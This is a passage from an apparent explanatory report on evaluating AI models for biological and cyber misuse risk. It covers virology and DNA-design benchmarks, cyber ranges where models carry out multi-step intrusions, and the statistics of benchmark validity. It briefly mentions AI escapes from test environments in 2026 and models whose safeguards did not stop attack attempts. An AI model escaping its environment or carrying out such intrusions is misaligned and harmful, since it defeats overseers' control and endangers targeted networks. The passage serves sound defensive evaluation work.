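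Sceptics cite both gaps as reasons to doubt that chatbots could help an amateur make a weapon. Ho and Berg only partly agree. Expert virologists do not seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other bottlenecks, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to do this, but do not rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution.

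Another reason Ho and Berg valued the VCT in June 2025 was that the other two tests were largely saturated. Most strong models scored near the top on those tests, so the scores no longer showed which was better.

### Scores in late 2026

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives results for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reflection, which makes Beam, ran each model three times on the text-only questions from the second version of the VCT and on three related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and World-Class Biology requires written answers about research scenarios.

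| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, second version, text only | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | Beam, 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

The last three expert reference levels in the table are higher than the average or median expert's score, according to SecureBio, so the typical expert did slightly worse than the table suggests. On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other. The test can no longer rank the leading models, although none is close to 100%.

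The best VCT score in the original comparison was 43.8%. Several free models now score above 50%. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the newer ones come from a revised test and exclude the 172 questions that need images. Still, people no longer need access to one leading company's product to get good written advice on virology problems. The strongest closed models are not in the table and may do better.

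Further high scores on tests like these would add little information. Evaluators learn more by testing whether a model can turn its knowledge into finished work.

### From answers to finished work

*ABC-Bench*, published in June 2026, gives models written instructions and a computer with programming and biology software. In one task, the model must divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join. In another, it must write code that makes a laboratory robot measure and mix the right liquids. A program checks the result against several criteria and gives partial credit. Models scored lowest and refused most often on a third task, which concerns the screening of DNA orders.

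The comparison group consisted of biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of programming. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and worked without AI. Together they put in 175 hours. Eight models tried each task ten times, with these average scores out of 1:

| | DNA design | Robot code |
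|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | 1.00 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The asterisks mark models that refused at least half of the samples. The scores exclude refusals, so they measure how well a model did only on the samples it answered, which may be better than an ordinary user would get.

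Every model beat the average expert on both tasks, but the expert average is misleading. The published averages and percentiles for the DNA task imply that seven of the twelve experts scored zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. Kimi K2.5 scored more than double the expert average but beat only the seven experts who scored zero.

Some experts made mistakes in biology and others in programming. *ABC-Bench* acknowledges that a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand rather than write code, and that a fairer comparison would allow this. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary for general readers, also notes that the models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. The results are good evidence that a model can do these jobs for someone who cannot program, but much weaker evidence that models understand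 molecular biology better than people with a PhD in it.

The DNA task is already becoming too easy to distinguish between models. Reflection gave it to the 13 open-weight models and counted an attempt as a pass only if it met all four criteria. Three models passed every time, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten target sequences at least once in three attempts. This pass rate cannot exceed the average partial-credit score for the same attempts, so open-weight models have probably improved since Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, although the two set-ups differed in other ways.

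Beam came first of the 13 on the pathogen questions but eleventh on DNA design, where it passed 23 of 28 completed attempts. An evaluator with only the pathogen result would have misjudged Beam's DNA design ability, which is a good reason to test both.

Writing robot code is the only task that the researchers also tried in a real laboratory. In June 2025 they gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit, the positions of the materials and webcam photographs of the robot. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the code. A human assistant tried to run the code and pasted any error messages back to the model, which usually fixed each error on the first attempt. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced correctly assembled DNA.

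The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. The researchers suspect that it did not always check its own work in simulation, while in the laboratory the assistant kept sending errors back to it until the code ran. Scores for a model working alone can therefore understate what it achieves with a patient helper, even one who adds no expertise. The experiment also covered only one routine step, using a kit with its own instructions in a laboratory that already had the robot. SecureBio cautions that the whole benchmark covers only a small part of what an attacker would need.

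### Can a chatbot operate specialist design tools?

Many of the most capable programs for biological design are specialised models trained on biological data. They tend to be awkward to use and offer newcomers little guidance, which gives some protection against misuse by people who lack the expertise. A general-purpose model that could run these tools on request would weaken that protection. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the first steps of running such tools.

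The first part of the study tested whether models could choose a suitable tool. Thirty-two questions described a function in the abstract, such as generating a protein structure, and 29 described a design goal that carried some risk. Models could search the web, and they answered each question both with a list of 53 tools to choose from and without one. The score was the share of suitable choices. On the abstract questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven scored only slightly lower without it.

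Accuracy dropped on the questions with a specific goal. Some of the drop came from refusals and content filters, especially among closed models, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the questions with a goal may have been harder, and the result does not prove that context confuses the models.

In the second part, models had to operate two tools, EVEscape, which predicts the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and ESM3, which designs new proteins. With EVEscape, a model had to navigate the tool's code, reproduce results that the researchers had removed from the original paper, and combine the right ones into a single number. An attempt succeeded only if that number was within 0.01 of the correct value. With ESM3, the model had to run a basic redesign of a protein. The researchers scored its process but did not check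 whether the resulting proteins would function.

Models that attempted the EVEscape task usually showed they could do it, but few succeeded in all ten tries. Failures often resulted from a single misstep or a small calculation error. ESM3 results were similarly mixed and depended on the protein. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, probably two of the strongest models in the study, hardly appear in the EVEscape results because refusals and filters stopped most of their attempts. Evaluators need a version of the model without those safeguards to estimate its capability, and the public version to estimate what an ordinary user can get.

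The researchers also varied how much biology the instructions contained, as a rough stand-in for users' expertise. Extra detail did not reliably help, and on one ESM3 task many models did worse with it. The added information was about biology, but the models mostly failed at handling data and running the software unaided. Lee and colleagues think that even someone who didn't know the tool could have prevented many of these failures by checking the model's work and asking questions, but they did not test this.

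The study has no human comparison group, so it shows what models can do but not how much they would help a life scientist who already has the tool's manual. It does suggest fast progress. OpenAI's late-2024 system card for o1 reported a 10% success rate for a specially trained model on a task using AlphaFold, another biological tool, and 0% for the other models tested, though the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

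### Which stages the tests cover

The table below matches the tests to the broad stages of biological work. "Operations" includes money, materials, premises and whatever happens after the laboratory work. "Dense" means many tasks that resemble the work, and "thin" means few tasks or tasks that only weakly resemble it. These labels are rough judgements.

| Test | Planning | Design | Written laboratory advice | Physical laboratory work | Operations |
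|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Thin | Thin | Thin | Absent | Thin |
| LAB-Bench and its successor | Dense | Dense | Thin | Absent | Absent |
| VCT | Absent | Absent | Dense | Absent | Absent |
| *ABC-Bench* | Absent | Thin | Thin | Thin | Absent |
| RAND's tool study | Absent | Thin | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| All together | Dense | Dense | Dense | Thin | Thin |

"Dense" in the last row needs some qualification. Most of the planning tasks involve finding and reading ordinary scientific literature, which is very different from planning an attack. Under design, software or a marking scheme does nearly all the checking, and a design that passes may still fail in a test tube. The only entry for physical work is three runs of one robot. Operations has only WMDP's historical questions, partly because a detailed public test of this stage would itself be a hazard.

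Physical work is the hardest stage to cover, mainly because its results are slow and expensive to check. To confirm that the robot had done a single routine step correctly, *ABC-Bench* had to put the assembled DNA into bacteria, grow them and send samples for sequencing. Real projects take days or weeks of trial and error, and Laurent and colleagues say their new test simplifies this repeated work and the laboratory execution itself.

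A failed experiment is also difficult to interpret. The model may have given bad advice, the person may have misunderstood good advice or had unsteady hands, or a reagent may have degraded. Evaluators always test the model together with the person or machine doing the physical work, and people differ greatly in skill. Separating the model's contribution from the person's requires a comparison group and many participants, so this evidence comes mainly from the trials discussed in a later section.

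Even a well-run laboratory test can misjudge how much a model would help an attacker. Ho and Berg point out that such tests could exaggerate the help, because harmless substitutes may be easier to work with than the real thing and evaluators usually provide equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. They add that the tests could also understate it, because real attackers may have more time and determination than paid volunteers. They suggest running laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each new model. On that schedule, a developer deciding whether to release a model will often have to rely on laboratory evidence from an older one. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

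## Choose cyber tests that match the steps

Cyber tests range from single questions to mock company networks. The longer tests leave out less, but none covers a complete attack on a defended target.

### Questions and puzzles

The simplest tests are requests for technical advice. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 prompts that an attacker might send a chatbot during an attack, such as a request to find the bug in a short script. The prompts do not mention a criminal purpose, and many could also come from a system administrator. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of them but got only 33% to 55% right. With the malicious purpose stated openly, the models complied with 64% to 81% of requests.

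Each prompt has a MITRE ATT&CK tactic label. Twenty-three prompts concern Defense Evasion and 18 concern Persistence. None concerns Initial Access, Lateral Movement (spreading from one machine to others on the network) or Resource Development (preparing tools and infrastructure). Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose techniques whose answers a program could check, and advice on getting into a network is hard to check this way because it depends on the exact target. As in biology, the coverage partly reflects what is easy to mark. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model could carry out the step itself.

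Capture-the-flag puzzles require the model to act. Cybench, a widely used set, takes its puzzles from human competitions and rates each one's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. This is more objective than asking someone how hard a puzzle looks. But the winning teams are much more skilled than typical professionals, and teams often work on several puzzles at once, so a first solve time of one hour does not mean an hour of ordinary work. Cybench also can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every task in it.

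The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a suite of 96 "narrow" tasks. They cover skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for experts with ten years or more. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

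These puzzles, like the 50 that Google DeepMind used, mostly test one skill at a time in a small, self-contained system. A real intruder has to work out which skill is needed, then keep working across many machines for hours or weeks.

### Flaws in real software

Unlike puzzles, whose designers plant the flaws, other benchmarks use mistakes that programmers made in real software. BountyBench has 40 such tasks from 25 software projects, all prepared by hand. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) automated most of the preparation and collected 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects. Half of its tasks involve more than 600,000 lines of code. Risk modellers also use Cybench and BountyBench to estimate damage, which a later section covers.

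In the full version of CyberGym-E2E, the model gets the code with no hint about where the flaw is. It has to find one, write an input that makes the program crash, and repair the code without breaking anything else. In an easier version, the model gets the crashing input and only has to repair the code. Each attempt had a limit of 90 minutes and, unless the table shows otherwise, $10.

| Model | Repair a known flaw | Find a flaw and trigger it | Find, trigger and repair |
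|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

The models look almost equal in the first column but differ greatly in the second. Finding the flaw is the bottleneck, because once a model had found and triggered one, it nearly always repaired it.

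Different columns are relevant to attackers and defenders. Attackers have no use for the repair, so the second column is closer to what a model offers them. In about two-thirds of its full successes, GPT-5.4 repaired a different flaw from the one the benchmark's makers intended. Any one flaw may be enough for an attacker, but a defender who fixes only one of several is still exposed.

Shi and colleagues used only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs, because a tool can automatically detect the crashes they cause. This leaves out many attacks on websites, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two of the seven attack types in DeepMind's basket.

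An attacker who can crash a program must also do much more to break in. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests this later work. The model starts with one of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and its score depends on how far it gets towards running code of its own choosing. In a joint assessment, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the most capable models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Its whole score was partial credit for earlier stages, so an evaluator who saw only the 32% might wrongly think it could take over a browser about a third of the time.

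### A simulated company network

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills. AISI's The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the phases of the attack: reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement, reverse engineering and establishing further access. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model can use standard security tools and up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

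In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. According to the joint assessment of Kimi K3, last updated in August, four publicly released closed models have finished the range, with the two best succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

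With only ten attempts each, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time even if both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of finishing. The improvement is probably real, though, because the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

Completion rates on a long chain can also rise quickly. If all 32 steps must succeed and each has the same independent chance of success, a model needs 96.3% reliability per step to finish 30% of the time and 98.4% to finish 60%. In practice, models tend to get stuck at particular steps, so the real pattern is less smooth, but a modest improvement at the right step can still double the completion rate.

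It is often unclear why a model got stuck. AISI points out that a model may lack the skill for a particular step, or may have the skill but lose track of a long plan. In the first test on Cooling Tower, in April, Mythos Preview could not finish the range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

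### What the missing defenders do to the result

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route that works. A model that gets through by trying everything therefore gets the same score as one that moves quietly, although a security team would probably catch the first model much sooner.

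AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once someone has directed it to do so and given it access. AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended network. As with other easy versions of a task, failure would be more informative than success, because adding defenders could only make the network harder to attack.

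The test may also understate what models can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens. An attacker with money could pay for them, but they help only if nobody stops the attack first, so they probably help less against a network with a good security team.

AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and responses to attacks in progress. These ranges should distinguish between models that now all finish The Last Ones. They will still differ from real systems, partly for safety reasons. After the escapes from test environments in 2026, CSIS argues that evaluators should not try to build perfect copies of the most sensitive real systems.

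Evaluators can also test defensive work on something close to a live system. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for security mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* justifies such trials by noting that tests in synthetic environments provide only a limited understanding of real-world use. Such an exercise shows that a model can find weaknesses in a system that wasn't built as a test, but not whether it could have used them to get through the whole network.

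### The length of task a model can complete

AISI also tracks progress with a single number, the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. AISI assigns a human completion time to each task in its narrow suite. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.
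2. Models attempt the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each.
3. AISI uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. At the revised rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly tripling.

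Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. At one doubling every 4.7 months, growth from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months, but AISI reported these results about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest cyber models of its time. AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

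The suite is now close to saturation. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI cannot see where the newest models would begin to fail. Without the token limit, it could not calculate a horizon for them. The limit keeps the results comparable over time but makes models look weaker than they are. The six longest tasks also have few human timings.

The earlier trend is better supported. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks used by the research non-profit METR. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

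The horizon is more useful for judging how soon tests will become outdated than for mapping what a model can contribute to an attack. It combines very different skills in one number and includes no ranges. A model that can take apart a program that would take an expert 12 hours may not be able to carry out a 12-hour intrusion.

### Do these tests capture real-world risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in February 2025 that cyber evaluations alone could not show how much risk a model poses. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. Researchers identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. The score gives them part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a capability that works.

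The frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect adoption if it cuts costs, lets attackers reach many more targets, requires less skill, or gets past defences at least as well as existing methods. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people it turns into attackers.

Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although language models write convincing emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, but they acknowledge that attackers may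 have been slow to adopt the technology.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point to research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an AI system. Thousands of papers had cited this work over a decade, yet the pair found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the most studied methods to cause harm.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own question test illustrates the argument. Despite the high compliance rate, they rated the risk from this kind of help as only moderate, because it sped up known techniques without allowing attacks on a much larger scale or letting a complete novice carry one out.

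Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework has gaps, but argue that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. Others may object that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities criminals will take up, so it is safer to test widely and treat the results as an early warning. A quick test can serve as an early warning without a full risk assessment, but a decision about safeguards needs more evidence.

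The 2026 tests address part of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism. The two researchers wanted evaluations of realistic attacks on valuable targets such as company networks, and The Last Ones comes much closer to that than a set of puzzles does. It also weakens one reason for their moderate rating. They warned that automating the work after a break-in, which The Last Ones simulates, could save a lot of labour and let attackers operate on a larger scale. By their own criteria, the risk to poorly defended networks should now be rated higher.

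Cost and access have also become smaller barriers. AISI puts the price of a full 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost. However, none of those three models finished the range, and a criminal cares about the cost per success. If a model finishes once in ten attempts, each success costs ten times the price of an attempt on average. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that AI agents often required custom software and great skill to build. Kimi K3 has since finished The Last Ones, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempt.

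Their request for a baseline remains largely unmet. The 20-hour figure is an estimate for an expert, so it doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could do on the same network with existing hacking tools. A range also can't show whether criminals will adopt a model or how much damage they would do, so evaluators need evidence from real intrusions, which a later section covers. The phishing figures no longer offer much reassurance because they end in 2024, before any model could finish a range.

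### Which phases the tests cover

The table uses ATT&CK's phase names, but splits Initial Access in two and adds a phase for making money, which the Golden Gate Institute includes in its attack chains. "Puzzles" refers to Cybench and AISI's narrow suite, and "real flaws" refers to BountyBench, CyberGym-E2E and ExploitBench. "Dense" and "thin" mean the same as in the biology table and are again rough judgements.

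| Phase | Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions | Puzzles | Real flaws | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, before the break-in | Thin | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Resource Development, including finding flaws | Absent | Thin | Dense | Thin |
| Initial Access through software | Absent | Thin | Thin | Absent |
| Initial Access by deceiving people | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
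| Execution and Privilege Escalation | Thin | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Persistence, and Command and Control | Thin | Absent | Absent | Thin |
| Defense Evasion | Thin | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Credential Access and Discovery | Thin | Absent | Absent | Dense |
| Lateral Movement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Dense |
| Collection and Exfiltration | Thin | Absent | Absent | Thin |
| Making money | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

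The reconnaissance in The Last Ones takes place inside the network, so it counts as Discovery here. Only the question test covers Defense Evasion, apart from DeepMind's private puzzles, which cover part of it. Until evaluators have results from defended ranges, they will know little about whether a model can avoid detection.

The table has no test for social engineering, deceiving people into giving up access or money. It is hard to test because the target is a person, and a program cannot check whether someone was deceived as it can check whether software crashed. The quality of a phishing email is a doubtful substitute. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails could waste these scammers' time by drawing replies from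 people who will never pay.

A better test would cover more of the work, such as researching victims and holding the long conversations that scammers use to gain someone's trust. The Golden Gate Institute expects AI to increase this type of crime, so the gap is serious. AISI has a framework for measuring how much text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

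## Check that a score means what it seems to mean

Even a test written for the right step can produce a misleading score. Evaluators can check for this in the same three ways as people who design exams and psychological tests. They can check content (whether the questions cover the step), construct (whether the score reflects the intended skill and not something else) and prediction (whether a good score goes with good performance outside the test).

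### Content

A test can cover less than its name suggests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a cyber test called "Autonomous Cyber Attack", in which a model must analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit. The test ends before an intruder would start working inside the network, so its score doesn't measure lateral movement or data theft, and adding more exploits to the test would not change that.

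Biology benchmarks built on published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory data. OpenAI therefore built BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, around raw experimental data.

### Construct

A test lacks construct validity when something other than the intended skill largely determines the score. One of Shanghai AI Lab's biology tests covers both a model's hazardous knowledge and its tendency to refuse to share it. If evaluators combine the two in one number, a model that knows a lot and refuses can look the same as one that knows little. The two models need different responses, because someone may be able to remove the first model's refusals.

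In cyber, for example, Claude Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's Cooling Tower range did not reflect the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the office network.

Comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models can help show whether a benchmark measures the skill it claims to. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct skills, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but the agreement was often about equally strong. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. One social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

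A high score on a biology test may reflect general ability more than skill in biology. Such a score is poor evidence that one particular step has become easier, though a generally able model could still help an attacker. If models rank similarly on biology and general ability tests, that doesn't show that any one of them lacks specific skill in biology. Desai and colleagues point out that two tests with the same label may disagree because their makers defined the skill differently, without either being wrong.

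### Prediction

Checking whether a score predicts other results takes the most work, because it requires a result from outside the test. In cyber, even performance on a closely related task can be hard to predict. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at repairing known flaws but clearly behind at finding them, so an evaluator who had only the repair scores would have picked the wrong model as the greater concern. Predicting success against a defended company from either score would be much harder to justify.

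In biology, Cai (2025) reported in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, that even GPT-4o matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice to novices in the laboratory trial. One likely reason for the difference is that the test gives the model the information it needs and requires a single reply. A novice may not know which details matter, and may leave out one that would have changed the answer.

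### Item response theory

An ordinary benchmark average gives a question that every model can answer the same weight as one that only the best can answer. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this difference. It uses the record of which AI models got which items (individual questions or tasks) right to estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty.

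In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model succeeds on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model's chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b. The zero on the scale is arbitrary, and analysts usually put it at the average model.

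In an invented example, an easy item has b = −1 and a hard one has b = 2, both with a = 1.5. An average model (θ = 0) has a 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, chance of getting the easy item right and a 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or 5%, chance of getting the hard one right. The last column below gives the expected score on a test with 90 of the easy items and 10 of the hard ones.

| Model's ability (θ) | Easy item | Hard item | Whole test |
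|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 94% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 95% | 99.5% |

Ability rises by two units each time, but the score rises by 20 points and then by only 5.5. Someone who saw only the last column would think progress had slowed, even though the chance of getting a hard item right rose by 45 percentage points both times.

An item's discrimination, a, matters as well. If the hard item had a = 0.3, the weakest of these models would get it right 35% of the time and the strongest 65%, so it would be hard to tell from one answer which model gave it. Sometimes a is negative, which means that stronger models do worse on the item. AI Engineer (2026), a conference talk on the method, treats this as a possible sign of a faulty item, such as one with a wrong answer key.

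The formula also shows where to focus testing. The information an item gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of success. For the model at θ = 2, one hard item from the example gives as much information as 23 easy ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at AISI, found that about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover a model's score on several benchmarks with hundreds of items.

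The one-parameter version of IRT gives every item the same discrimination, an assumption Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected on all eight safety benchmarks they studied. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing. By one criterion, this improved the fit on only one of the eight. Guessing probably matters more on a test like WMDP, where every question has four options. With a 25% floor, the average model's chance of answering the hard item correctly would be 29% instead of 5%.

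All these versions assume that a single ability lies behind the answers and that, for a given ability, success on one item doesn't affect success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the second assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks. That assumption clearly fails for a cyber range, where a model that never gets past step 5 can't try step 6. Analysts could treat the whole range as one item, but they would lose the detail about where models got stuck. The first assumption is easier to relax. BenchMIRT, a method from the research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once and which of them each question depends on most.

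A more practical difficulty is the small number of models. Exam boards have thousands of candidates, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models in what they believe is the largest such study of AI safety benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 items that seemed best at telling models apart, and estimated those items again from the other half. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, or 68% after a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values. Many dual-use tests have results for only about ten models, and item estimates from so few would be very unreliable.

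### Saturation and the tasks that still separate models

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, uses item response theory (IRT) to study what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. IRT can identify the items that separate newer models from older ones, but it cannot show whether those items matter to anyone planning harm. The researchers therefore combined it with a taxonomy of the tasks to help interpret the results.

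One study found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. It also found that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk.

The formula predicts part of that result. In the invented test above, going from θ = 2 to θ = 4 adds about one percentage point on each easy item and 45 on each hard one. Once models have mastered the easy tasks, gains can only appear on difficult ones. The result is worrying because of which tasks those are, and the same pattern would mean little if the remaining hard items had been obscure trivia.

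The link to risk is still theoretical, so the RAND analysis helps evaluators judge whether a test covers the relevant tasks, but leaves open whether its scores predict risk. Even so, it gives them a better way to report progress than an average, which may rise from 94% to 99.5% without showing which tasks a new model completes reliably that the previous one did not. A developer could list those tasks and match each to a workflow step.

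How many tasks count as uninformative depends on how saturation is defined. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 14 benchmarks, treats a whole benchmark as saturated above 90%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead counts a single item as saturated once the three strongest reference models of a half-year period all answer it correctly at the first attempt. Weaker models may still fail such an item. It may therefore be worth keeping for judging misuse, because it can show when a model that anyone can download catches up with the leading closed ones.

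A test can also stop separating models at scores well below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that errors in the questions can cap scores. The leading open-weight models, which nearly tied at about 60% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, may be equally good, or they may all be failing the same flawed questions. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations, but results for each question would help.

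Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder tests, but then they can't compare new models directly with old ones. If they run some models on both tests, item response theory (IRT) can put the results on one scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also finds some value in comparing pairs of models' answers to saturated questions, although the advantage shrinks under stricter definitions of saturation.

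### Scores that are too low or too high

Some errors come from how evaluators run a test rather than from its questions. Most of them leave signs in the data.

| Cause | Effect on score | Signs in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capability elicitation | Too low | The score climbs with more time, attempts or better prompts, and many attempts end at a limit |
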